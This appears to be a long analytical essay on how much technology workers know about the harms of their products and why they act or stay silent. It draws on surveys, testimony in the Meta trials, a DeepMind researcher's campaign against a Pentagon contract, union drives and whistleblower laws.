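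A single decision in a laboratory cannot show how people change over years in a job. An employee may start out curious, raise a concern, get no reply and stop reading about the product's effects. Her later ignorance would look like a choice, although her employer's silence caused it. The people most troubled by a product may also resign, leaving colleagues who are less inclined to look. On the other hand, someone who has spent five years on a product will come across much of its bad press whether or not she wants to. In the experiment by tho Pesch and colleagues, participants became less likely to ignore information in the later rounds, but the experiment lasted only ten days.

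### Chosen or imposed?

An employee's ignorance is imposed when she would look at the information but can't, or would suffer for doing so. The best way to tell whether she has chosen not to know is to make looking easy and safe and see whether she looks.

Few of the cases at Google and other companies meet both conditions. Staff without clearance cannot look at a classified network, and after the firings of 2019 some Google employees did not feel safe opening documents they were allowed to read. The DeepMind staff who overlooked the lifelong ban in their contracts are a better example, because nobody kept them from knowing about it and they could read their own copies in private. But they were probably inattentive rather than avoiding bad news.

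A company could test whether its own employees avoid this kind of information. Suppose the mapping company puts two links on every engineer's dashboard, one to a page about how fast the location service runs and the other to a page about who uses it and what complaints have come in. Each page takes two minutes to read, and the company promises not to record who opens which. If 60% of engineers open the page about speed, the other 40% are a measure of plain inattention. If 55% open the page about complaints, few engineers are avoiding bad news, and their earlier ignorance was probably the company's doing. If only 25% open it, many may prefer not to know.

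The gap between the two pages would still be an imperfect measure of avoidance. Engineers may see speed as part of their job and complaints as someone else's, or they may have already read about the complaints. Asking them beforehand what they know and which page they expect to find useful would help distinguish these reasons from avoidance.

The promise of privacy has to be credible. If lawyers have warned staff that anyone who reads about harm may have to testify about it, reading the page is risky even if everyone has access to it. A company that fears lawsuits over its own research has a reason to give such warnings.

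Employees' ignorance is sometimes partly their own choice and partly imposed by managers. Managers who put a report on stalking in an open folder, under a dull title, and tell no one about it can truthfully say that any employee could have read it. The experiments with defaults suggest that many employees would have read it if it had appeared on their screens. An engineer who never looked for the report is partly responsible for not knowing, and so are the managers who made it easy not to look.

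## What employees know and whether knowing changes anything

Evidence about what technology workers know comes mostly from what they say about themselves in surveys and interviews, because there is no experiment like the one with two links. Facebook and Google have also unintentionally provided evidence of what happens when some employees know a great deal.

### What workers say in surveys

In early 2019 the polling firm Ipsos MORI surveyed 1,010 British technology workers for Doteveryone, a think tank that promoted responsible technology. Miller and Coldicutt (2019), in *People, Power and Technology*, report that 28% had encountered a decision at work about a technology that they felt could have "negative consequences for people or society". Respondents' examples included addictive features, excessive monitoring, job losses and a product that went on sale without proper testing.

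The figure was 47% among senior managers and executives, more than twice the rate among junior staff. One would expect this gap if companies divide information by rank, since senior people see more of the decisions. Senior people have also usually had longer careers, and so more time to come across a bad decision.

The survey does not measure how many workers are unaware of harm caused by their products. An engineer whose product hurt nobody would answer no, but so would an engineer at the mapping company who had never heard about people following their former partners.

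It is more informative about what people do once they know. Of the 287 who had seen such a decision, 51% raised it with colleagues, 47% with a manager or human resources, and 29% with an outside body. Eighteen percent left the company, and only 10% did nothing. Of those who reported a concern, 79% said it was resolved satisfactorily.

Some of these answers seem too favourable. The 29% would mean that about one in twelve British technology workers had taken a concern about their work to an outside body, which seems high. A manager can also resolve a concern by explaining the decision, without changing the product. Still, few people who noticed a harmful decision said they had kept entirely quiet about it.

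*A New Digital Divide* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports on a mid-2024 smartphone survey of 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley. Of these, 78% agreed that people who create technology can unintentionally undermine democratic ideals such as civil liberties or fair elections, and 12% disagreed. About half of those who agreed saw unintended harm in their own company's products. More than half of all respondents had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

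These developers knew about their products' wider effects, at least in general terms. Yet when Miklian and Hoelscher asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that somebody could use to watch citizens, 74% said they would still build it. The other 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

Nine in ten people in the British survey acted on a concern, and three in four in the Californian survey would comply. Both can be true because the surveys measured different things. A worker who complained to a colleague and then built the feature would count as having acted in the first survey and complied in the second. The Californian question was also hypothetical, and a security feature that somebody could misuse may still be worth building.

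Among developers at start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, 38% thought their product was doing society more harm than good, compared with 11% at companies with more than 1,000. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that start-ups may work on riskier ideas, or that employees of big companies may be warier of admitting harm. Compartmentalisation could produce the same pattern, because in a company of 30 people everyone tends to hear who the customers are. The start-up figure comes from only about 63 people.

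### Who chooses to answer

Suppose the mapping company has 10,000 employees, of whom 2,000 worry about its products. Somebody posts an online questionnaire about ethics. It appeals more to the worried employees, so 30% of them fill it in, compared with 5% of the others. Of the 1,000 replies, 600 come from worried employees, so 60% of the workforce appears to be worried when the true figure is 20%.

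The British survey is less exposed to this problem than most because, according to Ipsos' *Technology Professionals Survey*, it used an online panel. People usually join such panels to answer questions on any subject rather than because they care about one. Miklian and Hoelscher call their results exploratory because their sample does not represent all developers, and they warn that respondents may have given answers that made them look good.

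The newest efforts do not fill the gap. AIWI, the whistleblower group that asked AI companies to publish their policies, has designed an anonymous survey of people at leading AI companies with Coventry University, but it is most likely to reach employees who already follow a whistleblower group. Lenny's Newsletter (2026) ran a large survey of technology workers, but it was about their careers, and it found that burnout had risen by 11 points in a year. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) asked computer science students in Canada and the United States which harmful companies they would refuse to apply to, but students have not yet had to give up a salary.

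An open letter is even more selective, because it includes only people who agree with it and are willing to sign. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed one in July 2026, as concern about the technology's dangers grew. The number is weak evidence of what their colleagues thought, but it shows that at least 1,300 people knew enough to be worried and still worked at those companies.

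### What developers count as harm

An employee can know exactly what a product does and still not think of it as harmful. In *Implementing Ethics in AI*, Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) interviewed eight people in Finland who worked on three AI prototypes for healthcare. The prototypes were a statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation, a speech-based tool to help with diagnosis, and an indoor navigation tool.

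The developers considered only physical harm relevant, and thought none of their systems could cause it. A data analyst on the first project said that his tool might affect how a region distributed its funds, or lead a school to take useless action, but "no one is going to die because of it". He had identified both effects without help, so he did not dismiss them out of ignorance. A child whose school acted on a mistaken prediction might well consider the result harmful.

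None of the three teams had discussed how their system might affect the people it was for. The speech tool could influence whether someone was diagnosed with a memory illness, yet its developers thought it enough to tell users that the system did not make the formal diagnosis. They did take responsibility for bugs and data security, for which they had established procedures. Vakkuri and colleagues think developers were also concerned about social effects but had no method for dealing with them.

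In a companion study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) spoke to six people at five companies, ranging from firms with fewer than 25 staff to a consultancy with more than 100,000. All six agreed that it was useful for their organisation to take ethics into account, but said their development practices did not do so. The development lead at a healthcare firm said strict regulations made the team think about ethics even less, because the rules had already settled the matter.

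Fourteen people are too few to represent an industry, and the studies are seven years old. AI professionals may now think more broadly. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, interviewed 57 of them in 2021 and 2023 and found that they struggled to decide who was responsible for AI's effects on society, which implies that they recognised such effects. They also found it hard to keep up with new information about AI. Employees may therefore not know some things about their products because they have no time to read about them, rather than because anyone is withholding the information.

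### Concerned but unable to act

In *It's about power* (2023), Widder and three colleagues asked software engineers to name their own ethical concerns rather than giving them a list of principles. They collected 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 people across five continents. The concerns included military work, surveillance, privacy and advertising, and ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist. Even engineers in relatively strong positions often could not resolve their concerns, because doing so went against their employer's incentives or because they could not afford to lose the job. For these engineers, more information about harm would have added to the problems they already could not fix.

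Colleagues can also limit what a person feels able to say. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) had three company teams and a group of activists play a card game about what could go wrong with various AI products. They then asked the players how these conversations compared with their usual ones. The players said that "scope" usually determined which concerns they could raise. For example, an engineer may be free to ask whether a camera system recognises everyone equally well, but not whether the company should sell it. Seniority within the team also affected what people felt able to say.

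The game widened the conversation, but Widder and colleagues doubt it would change any products. They think its main use is to help employees find colleagues who share their concerns. Only 12 employees took part. Many teams the researchers approached were reluctant because their work was sensitive, so those who agreed may have been unusually open.

An engineer at an AI start-up in San Francisco described a similar lack of influence in *Accidental Architects*, an interview published by Psst.org, a non-profit that helps technology workers disclose information in the public interest. The company has fewer than 20 people and tests how well AI models perform in fields such as finance. But when the engineer texted the boss one evening to suggest testing whether AI also serves people such as teachers and applicants for public benefits, the boss liked the idea, and within months the company had contracts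 with non-profits.

Later the boss began to consider working for government agencies. He said that anyone who was uncomfortable could say so, but the engineer thought the opportunity was too lucrative for the boss to turn down. Only one of 16 colleagues immediately objected to working with the CIA. The engineer had come to the United States as a student and depended on the job to stay in the country, and the boss was helping with the visa. "If I weren't an immigrant, I'd probably have more courage," the engineer said.

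A start-up of this size has little room for compartmentalisation. The boss told his staff what he was planning, and according to the engineer, most of them saw no great problem with it. This is one person's impression, and people who talk to a whistleblower organisation are likely to be more critical than their colleagues.

Employees who know about a harm may not know whom to tell. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign for the publication of whistleblowing policies, cites interviews with current and former insiders at leading AI companies, many of whom did not know, understand or trust the internal channels for raising concerns.

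### Facebook when its research was open

Facebook before the autumn of 2021 is the best natural test of whether openness changes what a company does. Frances Haugen's leak showed that staff could read much of one another's work. If employees' ignorance had been the main obstacle to safer products, Facebook should have been unusually good at fixing the problems its researchers found.

After Frances Haugen alleged that Meta knew its products were unsafe for children, Mark Zuckerberg replied in October 2021 that the company constantly used research to improve them. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, emailed Zuckerberg to raise his own safety concerns, and in August 2026 he told a jury in Oakland that Zuckerberg's statement was "so false, every part of it".

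Béjar worked at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021 to study the wellbeing of teenagers on Instagram. He was the first witness for the states that accused Meta of addicting children. He did not think the company lacked knowledge, and said it was "common knowledge" there that most parents had no time to understand its products. Meta could also have flagged potentially millions of users it suspected of being under 13, but adopted a policy of "don't ask, don't tell".

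A former Meta executive told jurors that the company changed the design of its products only if Zuckerberg ordered it, according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months," he said. Jurors also heard recorded testimony from Elena Davis, a Meta researcher, who read from her own report that the company could change Facebook to make it less habit-forming.

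Béjar, who has been a key witness against Meta at four trials, conceded to Meta's lawyer that the company employed hundreds of people to work on safety, including some he considered well qualified. He also conceded that he had not worked directly with Zuckerberg during his second period there and that, as a contractor, he had lacked access to some resources. His account of how decisions reached the top is therefore partly inference.

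He also admitted that when he helped his daughter set up an Instagram account, he did not know what harm she would face. She wanted to discuss cars with other women and received misogynistic comments, some about her breasts. He may have been between his two periods at the company then, with no access to its research, but six years there, some as an engineering director, had not led him to expect such comments. She still has the account, which suggests that even a family with unusually good information about the risks may find the product worth using.

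Inside Facebook, openness gave people who objected some evidence to use, but not the final say. It had a much larger effect outside. Haugen was one of tens of thousands of employees, and her leak set off the states' investigation, which ended in Meta's settlement. Meta's executives restricted access to sensitive research soon after the leak, so they evidently thought it mattered who could read it.

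The test has a serious weakness because it shows only what employees could have read. If one engineer in fifty opened the research on teenagers, most of the others knew no more than they would have at a secretive company. There is also no otherwise identical company with closed files to compare Facebook with. And safety research may have led to many small improvements that never came up in court because the states had no reason to mention them.

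### A well-informed campaign at Google

Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who opposed Google's classified contract with the Pentagon, knew about the negotiations months before Google signed. According to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, which he published on 15 July 2026, his campaign began after he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the federal department whose immigration officers shot two people dead in January. In February he turned to the Pentagon, which was pressing AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models.

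He reasoned that Google would not much mind losing a hundred ordinary research engineers, but might fear losing a few people it could not replace. He decided that one might be enough. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and had publicly criticised the immigration authorities.

Turner thought a larger group would be easy to break up, because the company could offer a few members a bonus to stay and the rest would then lose confidence in one another. The arithmetic supports this. If each of ten people independently had an 80% chance of carrying out a threat to resign, the chance that all ten would do so would be 0.8^10, or about 11%.

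Besides relying on Dean, Turner posted a message in DeepMind's internal discussion channel that more than 125 colleagues marked with a heart, then wrote to them privately. A petition asking Dean to resist the deal collected about 250 signatures within a day or two. Turner also recruited 8 of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, and encouraged Dean to sign it. The New York Times reported that the brief added to some officials' fears that Google might agree to a contract and later withdraw. Turner considers this his main effect on the negotiations.

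Meanwhile, Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, and discussed his concerns with Dean over lunch. Dean did not take up his suggestion to lead a review body. Turner then sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. According to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, they never told him what they thought. Senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not accept such terms. He wrote a memo explaining why it would, but could not persuade them.

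Late in the evening of 27 April, Turner learned from a Signal group chat that Google had signed the contract. He resigned, and when he published his essay he knew of only one other person who had left over it. Others followed in the autumn. Dean left in August, but no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon.

This is only Turner's account. He will not discuss the details of the lunch, and he infers from the contract's weak terms that Dean never threatened to resign. Dean may have objected forcefully in private and failed to change the outcome. Google publicly defended the contract as support for national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*.

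By contrast, Google ended its work on Project Maven and Dragonfly after employees found out about them. One difference is that refusing the Pentagon had become more damaging to a company's business. Fortune (2026) reports that several competitors accepted terms similar to Google's, and that when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months.

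The employees who did most to stop the Dragonfly project were privacy staff who could take away the data it needed. Turner had no such power and could only ask people who did. He also reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract in 2026, apparently because of an ethics review. If he is right, a few informed reviewers had the authority to achieve something that hundreds of informed colleagues could not.

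### Why employees do not act

An employee who does nothing about a harmful product may not know about the harm, may be unable to change anything, or may have good reasons to keep quiet.

The best evidence that employees did not know comes from people who acted as soon as they learned something, such as the Clarifai engineer who left Maven, Jack Poulson, and the privacy staff who confronted Dragonfly's executives. In each case, they learned a specific fact about their own work while they could still do something about it.

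General awareness has a much weaker effect. Most of the Californian developers thought technology could damage democracy, but most would build the surveillance feature anyway. Facebook's employees could read about Instagram's effects on teenagers for years before Haugen copied the documents. Ignorance cannot explain what people did when they knew, though it may explain why more of their colleagues did not join them.

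A lack of power is consistent with the experiences of Turner and the engineers in *It's about power*, but it does not explain why 79% of the British workers who reported a concern were satisfied with the result. Employees may have some influence over a feature that a manager can change in a week, but very little over a contract that the chief executive wants, like the one Turner tried to change.

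Employees' fear of the consequences is easiest to see when their circumstances change. Most of Google's outspoken critics had resigned or were about to, although leaving gave them no more knowledge or influence. The start-up engineer named a visa as the obstacle. Even Turner, who was unusually free of such pressure, was unemployed when he published his essay.

Fear and lack of power are hard to separate because each makes the other worse. Suppose an engineer would give up $100,000 to stop a harmful project, and speaking up would cost her a promotion worth $5,000. If she has a 1% chance of succeeding, the attempt is worth $1,000 to her and she stays quiet. With the same courage and knowledge but a 10% chance, the attempt is worth $10,000 and she speaks up.

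Even if they knew the facts, many employees probably would not want to object. In the British survey, 81% said that technology had benefited society, and 90% that it had benefited them personally. Only 11% of the Californian developers at large companies thought their product did more harm than good. An engineer who knows that the mapping company's service helps stalkers may also know that it helps ambulances find people who cannot describe where they are. She could reasonably decide to keep working on it.

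Some employees stay silent because they support the projects that upset their colleagues, not because they are ignorant or afraid. They may think that a democratic government should have the best available AI, or that a censored search engine is better for Chinese users than no Google at all.

Miller and Coldicutt found technology workers significantly more positive about technology than the British public. Employees may be better informed, but optimists are also more likely to take such jobs, and people tend to think well of whatever pays them. A favourable view of technology in general is also weak evidence of what employees think of a particular product. In the same British sample, 28% had seen a harmful decision and 45% thought the government regulated their industry too little.

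AI researchers are the hardest case to interpret. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Fortune cites, the typical respondent saw a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. That is a far worse outcome than any considered in the 2019 interviews. Some respondents may keep working because they think the likely benefits justify the risk, others because they think the risk would be just as large if they resigned, and others simply because they like the work. The figure alone doesn't show which reason applies.

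A survey could separate these explanations better than existing surveys do. It would ask employees whether they knew of a specific harm from their own product, then ask those who did what they would do if nobody could trace a complaint to them, and what they would do if they were certain it would succeed. Employees who would complain only if untraceable are afraid, while those who would complain only if sure of success feel powerless. Those who would do nothing in either case probably think the product is worth the harm, or don't much care.

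## Measures that give employees a wider view

Telling the mapping company's engineer about the stalking will help only if ignorance kept her from acting. If she already knew but feared for her job, she needs protection, and if she had no say over the service, she needs some authority. Most measures that companies, employees and lawmakers have tried or proposed provide only one of the three (information, protection or authority), and researchers have tested very few.

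### Impact assessments

An impact assessment is a form or report in which a team works out, usually before launch, whom its product could hurt. The person who completes it has to find out how people will use the product, and anyone who reads it learns this too. Canada's federal government publishes the assessments that its departments complete for automated decision systems, so a programmer there can look up a system that uses her code. If a company sends the form only to a review team, other employees don't get this information.

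The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed often learned little from such forms. One had to explain on a privacy questionnaire how his team secured its stored data, which only the IT department knew. Another, who built body-scanning technology, found questions about the wider business confusing because answering them felt like overstepping his authority. He could have learned a good deal by taking those questions to the sales team. But teams commonly passed the forms to contractors because "every task can be a trap", meaning it could take surprisingly long. A contractor who learns who the customers are takes that knowledge away when the contract ends.

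An assessment also needs someone with the authority to insist on it. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), the law professors Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared two US departments that had to assess the privacy risks of putting radio chips in travel documents. The Department of Homeland Security, which had an expert privacy office with some independence, assessed them more thoroughly than the State Department. Two departments are a small sample, but privacy staff also mattered in Dragonfly because they could block the use of data.

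### Meeting the people affected

The best evidence that personal contact changes behaviour comes from a call centre. In 2007 the psychologist Adam Grant and his colleagues had some university fundraisers spend a few minutes with a student whose scholarship their calls had helped to pay for. A month later, these fundraisers were spending more than twice as long on the phone each week and raising well over twice as much money. Fundraisers who had not met a student hardly changed.

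These fundraisers met somebody they had helped. An engineer who met a woman whose former husband had used the product to track her might work harder on a fix, or might feel accused and avoid the next meeting.

The body-scanning team found it cheaper to scan themselves. They told one another about their intensely personal reactions and changed the design after pilot studies. Widder and Nafus doubt that this method can teach people how a product feels to someone very different from them. A team of healthy young engineers might not notice what would upset a person with an eating disorder.

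Contact with customers has a similar gap, because the people a product harms may not be its customers. The woman in the example never chose to use the location service. An engineer would be more likely to hear about her by answering complaints for a month than by meeting the firms that buy the service.

Rotating staff through such a job is slow. If the mapping company has 1,000 engineers and sends ten a month, it will need more than eight years to reach everyone. At that rate, sending one person from each of its 100 teams would take ten months, but the rest of each team would then depend on what that person tells them.

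### Telling staff who uses their component

Some of the people Widder and Nafus interviewed wanted to know where their software ended up. The mapping company could tell its engineers with little extra work, because its billing system already records who pays. If customers want confidentiality, a monthly page could group them by type, such as weather apps, delivery firms and companies that sell location histories, and show how many requests each type makes.

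The page would not cover what happens after a customer resells the data, and it would be harder to write for software that anyone can download. A researcher who studied the users of a machine-learning framework told Widder and Nafus that he knew all his clients and that none did anything harmful. He expected to lose track once the company released the framework publicly and had perhaps 10,000 clients.

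No experiment has measured what such a page would change. The nearest evidence is anecdotal. Jack Poulson, for example, found Chinese on his project's list of languages, which led him to question Google's managers and then resign.

Without such a page, employees have to find the information themselves. Mozilla Foundation's *With Great Tech Comes Great Responsibility*, a collection of advice from people in the industry, tells students starting at large companies to find out whether teams share information and whether workers can ask how people use the products. If the answers are hard to find, it suggests searching internal resources and sharing the results with colleagues. This is good advice at an open company, but elsewhere it can carry a risk that reading a page sent by the employer does not. In 2019, Google fired four engineers for what it called systematic searches of colleagues' work.

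### Three proposals from Widder and Nafus

Widder and Nafus propose three ways to deal with modularity, which they blame for much of the separation between engineers and the effects of their work. Their interviews support this explanation better than they support the proposals, which Widder and Nafus present as hypothetical.

The easiest measure is to keep the modules and improve the documentation passed between them. A model card would follow the power-plant camera's model from the researchers to the library, the integrator and the plant, and each would add what it knew about the model's flaws and uses. A manager would decide who writes which part, so engineers might report accuracy while sales staff describe customers. Companies could adopt this quickly because it would barely change anyone's job. But information would flow mostly downstream, so the researchers might still never hear about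 the guards, even though the guards would learn about the training data. Engineers would also have no need to think about anything outside their own section of the card.

They next propose strengthening the connections between companies so that information flows both ways. Customers would routinely ask suppliers whether people had consented to the use of their data and whether the workers who labelled it were paid fairly, as buyers of physical goods often do. Contracts could require suppliers to answer. Companies would tell their developers about harmful incidents elsewhere in the industry. Suppliers can also make misuse harder, though not impossible. One participant's team had removed parts of its software that made it too easy to turn a face-detection tool into one that identifies people.

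Some companies would resist these measures, since being candid about a product's limits can cost them money. Widder and Nafus cite a study in which AI start-ups hid their work on ethics from investors. Even with the measures in place, people harmed by a product would have no guaranteed way to reach its makers.

The most radical proposal is to give up modularity and build a system for one purpose with the people it will affect. The anthropologist Mary Gray worked this way with community health workers in North Carolina on a patient intake form, meeting weekly for 19 months. Anyone who wrote software for that form would know whom it was for. This approach is very slow, and it is unclear what such a team should do about the general-purpose tools it still needs, such as compilers. It may suit a health service better than a company whose software has a million users.

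### Open secrecy

Some projects have to stay secret, at least for a while, but a company can still tell its staff that a secret exists and roughly what it concerns. Borpujari (2021), in *Open Secrecy and Social Capital in Technological Innovation*, calls this open secrecy and finds several degrees of it in the Manhattan Project. People might learn only that something was secret, or they might also learn why it mattered or part of what it was.

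Oppenheimer's recruiters told scientists that they would be working on a secret military project that could help end the war, but not that it would build a bomb. John Manley, one of the recruiters, could not tell them where the laboratory was and had never been there himself. He recalled that most of them agreed to come.

A little information helped the Manhattan Project solve a problem with uranium enrichment. Philip Abelson, a physicist who was enriching uranium for the Navy, had complained that the project would not share its results with him. He heard from people at Columbia University that their own enrichment work was in trouble, though not why. From this he saw that his method might help, and he got word to Oppenheimer through a man he met in the balcony of a Washington theatre. The project adopted the method, and Groves later said he regretted not combining the techniques sooner.

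Partial information can also mislead people. The physicist Richard Tolman asked a colleague, Joseph Hirschfelder, about the requirements for a gun without telling him its purpose. Hirschfelder noticed that the gun resembled a British device for breaking through the concrete over German submarine pens, so he did not connect it with atomic energy. Clarifai's chief executive may have similarly misled staff when he told them that their secret project involved "analytics" and would save lives.

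Borpujari argues that open secrecy makes people more willing and able to help while protecting the main secret. The argument is plausible, but it comes from a conference draft that covers only the Manhattan Project and does not measure the benefits. The project's staff were trying to win a war, which may have made them more patient with secrecy than software engineers would be.

For Heron, its secret border project, the mapping company could tell all employees that a government border agency was paying for a project that used the location service, and give a date by which it expected to say more. The agency's name, the places it watched and the code could stay with the team. An engineer who objected to tracking people at borders would then know enough to ask for other work, which she would not if the company told her only that it had a "public-sector logistics customer".

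Telling employees about contracts would help even where the details are on a classified network. Google cannot tell its staff what the Pentagon asks Gemini, but it could have told all of them that the contract existed and what uses it allowed.

### Refusing work and joining reviews

In 2018, Google employees asked for an ethics review that included ordinary staff and for enough openness to choose what they worked on. That November, about 20,000 of them walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and one of their demands was an employee representative on the board. An employee director would see a great deal but would have a duty of confidentiality, so colleagues might learn little. A review panel that included employees could inform more people if it published its decisions internally.

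Employees have also asked for a right to refuse work. In October 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company would support staff who wanted to move to another project because they objected to military work. Such transfers help only employees who know what they are working on. Poulson could not have asked for a transfer from Dragonfly before he found out that he might be contributing to it.

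It is also hard to say how far such a right should reach. British law lets medical staff refuse to participate in abortions, and in 2014 two Scottish midwives argued that this covered supervising colleagues who took part. The Supreme Court disagreed and limited the right to people who take part directly. A similar rule at Google would protect an engineer who adapts a model for a drone, but not one who maintains the storage system the model runs on.

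### The union drive at Google DeepMind

In May 2026 employees at DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that an earlier vote among employees showed support for a union. The organisers ran that vote themselves, so it is weak evidence of what the whole office thinks.

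DeepMind UK staff seeking to unionise wanted Google to restore its promise not to develop AI for weapons, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds, Fortune reports. They also wanted the Israeli and American militaries to stop using Google's AI, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. An ethics body could tell staff more about contracts, but only if its members could see them and report back.

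Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters, this opened a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. If talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. The British government's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1* sets out the procedure.

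By 1 December the 1,200 employees had not held the formal vote, though Steinhorn reports that it would happen soon. The union would win if more employees voted for it than against it. Before the Employment Rights Act 2025, a union seeking recognition by law also needed the support of at least 40% of the workforce concerned, or 480 people here. The organisers hope more than half the office will vote.

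In November, Google separately agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters after a change in the law*).

DeepMind's managers argue that a union could negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, according to Steinhorn. The law largely supports them. When the committee orders recognition, the employer has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but over other matters only if it agrees to. A recognised union can demand only the information it needs for that bargaining, and the employer can withhold anything it received in confidence or whose disclosure would harm national security. A union could therefore win recognition and still have no legal right to see the Pentagon contract.

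Its members would have to rely on their bargaining power, which is unusually strong. DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and Steinhorn reports that the company has had no layoffs in years. Her account leans towards the organisers. She interviewed two of them and Sofia Liguori, and her newsletter's publisher, The Worker Agency, works on labour campaigns.

### Laws that protect people who speak up

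California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained or started to train an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or use a contract to silence them. Roughly, such a risk involves a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone build a biological weapon. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague who can investigate.

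These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If 100 of a company's 5,000 employees do this work, the law protects those 100, who already have the risk reports. The other 4,900 have the weaker protection of an older Californian law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking and so may not cover a warning about a model that is dangerous but legal.

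Other parts of SB 53 do more for those 4,900. Companies with revenue above $500 million have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of each new frontier model when they release it. An employee on any team can read these documents, although companies may remove trade secrets. But because the documents concern catastrophes, an engineer will not learn from them whether the product harms teenagers or puts people out of work.

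The European Union protects a wider group. Under the AI Act's timetable, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the Act since 2 August 2026. It protects workers, contractors and former staff in any job if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a breach has occurred. They can report to their employer or directly to a regulator, and to the public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The directive protects only reports about breaches of the law, and the AI Act does not cover systems built solely for military use. The directive also would not help DeepMind's London staff with a complaint under British law, since Britain has left the EU.

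US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect employees and contractors on any team who report a breach of federal law involving AI to a regulator, Congress or a supervisor. It would also protect those who report a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law has been broken. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the next Congress begins in January 2027.

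All three would weaken contract terms, such as non-disparagement clauses, that stop employees from making the reports the laws cover. But most of those reports go to managers or regulators, and colleagues learn of them only if someone makes the matter public. SB 53 requires large developers to send monthly updates on the investigation to an employee who anonymously reports a danger, but it does not require them to tell other teams. None of these laws requires a company to tell the people who build a product how others use it, so employees may not know about dangers they could otherwise report.

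### A right to know

American factory workers used to have a similar problem, because a drum of solvent might be labelled only with a brand name. After unions campaigned for a "right to know" and several states passed laws, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator, issued its Hazard Communication Standard in 1983. Manufacturers must now label hazardous chemicals and write a safety data sheet for each. Employers must keep the sheets where workers can read them on every shift, and train workers when they start a job and whenever a new hazard is introduced.

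Under this rule, the worker does not need to suspect anything or ask anyone, whereas whistleblower laws apply only after an employee has found out about a danger and decided to report it.

The standard also lets a manufacturer keep a chemical's identity secret if it is a trade secret, but the manufacturer must still disclose what the chemical does to people and how to handle it safely. In an emergency, the manufacturer must also tell the treating doctor what the chemical is. Under a similar rule, the mapping company could keep its algorithm and its customers' names secret but would have to tell engineers that people use the service for stalking.

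The analogy has an important limit. A worker has a reason to read the sheet because the chemical can hurt her, and she can protect herself by putting on gloves. The location service hurts strangers rather than the engineer, who may need a manager's permission to change it.

Even for chemicals, the evidence of benefit is incomplete. Robson and colleagues (2012) reviewed randomised trials of workplace safety training and found strong evidence that the training changed workers' behaviour, but too little evidence to conclude that it reduced injuries or illness.

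Another limit of the chemical rule is that manufacturers have to consider the available evidence about a chemical but do not have to test it. This would matter more in technology, because a software company under a similar rule could keep its data sheets short by never studying harm, and fear of lawsuits already gives it a reason to avoid such studies. A useful rule for software would therefore have to require some research as well as disclosure. It could start with information a company can hardly avoid having, such as complaints, reports of misuse and the types of customer that pay for each component.

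### Objections to a wider view

The most obvious objection is that better-informed employees can leak more. Facebook let staff read one another's research, and Frances Haugen's leak led to a $17 billion settlement. After that, a company will hesitate to show every engineer a page of complaints. If a leak exposes real harm, though, it hurts the company, not society.

Theft of AI models is a better reason for secrecy, but it applies mainly to weights and training methods. The company should still be careful with descriptions of misuse, because step-by-step instructions for getting around a safeguard would help others do the same. Engineers outside the safety team could usually manage with only a description of the harm.

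Employees also have limited time. If 1,000 engineers each spend ten minutes a month reading a page about customers and complaints, the reading takes about 167 hours in total, roughly one person's working month. That is reasonable for one page, but if the privacy, safety, legal and ethics teams each send several, engineers will probably stop reading them.

Reviews and discussions also slow work down. One person told Widder and Nafus that his company was already losing customers and did not want talk about ethics to hold up every use. A short delay might be worthwhile for a system that tracks garment workers but not for a weather app, so a company could reserve longer reviews for a few types of customer. Skipping a review can also cause delays, as it did for Google's executives when the privacy staff learned about the Dragonfly searches from the press.

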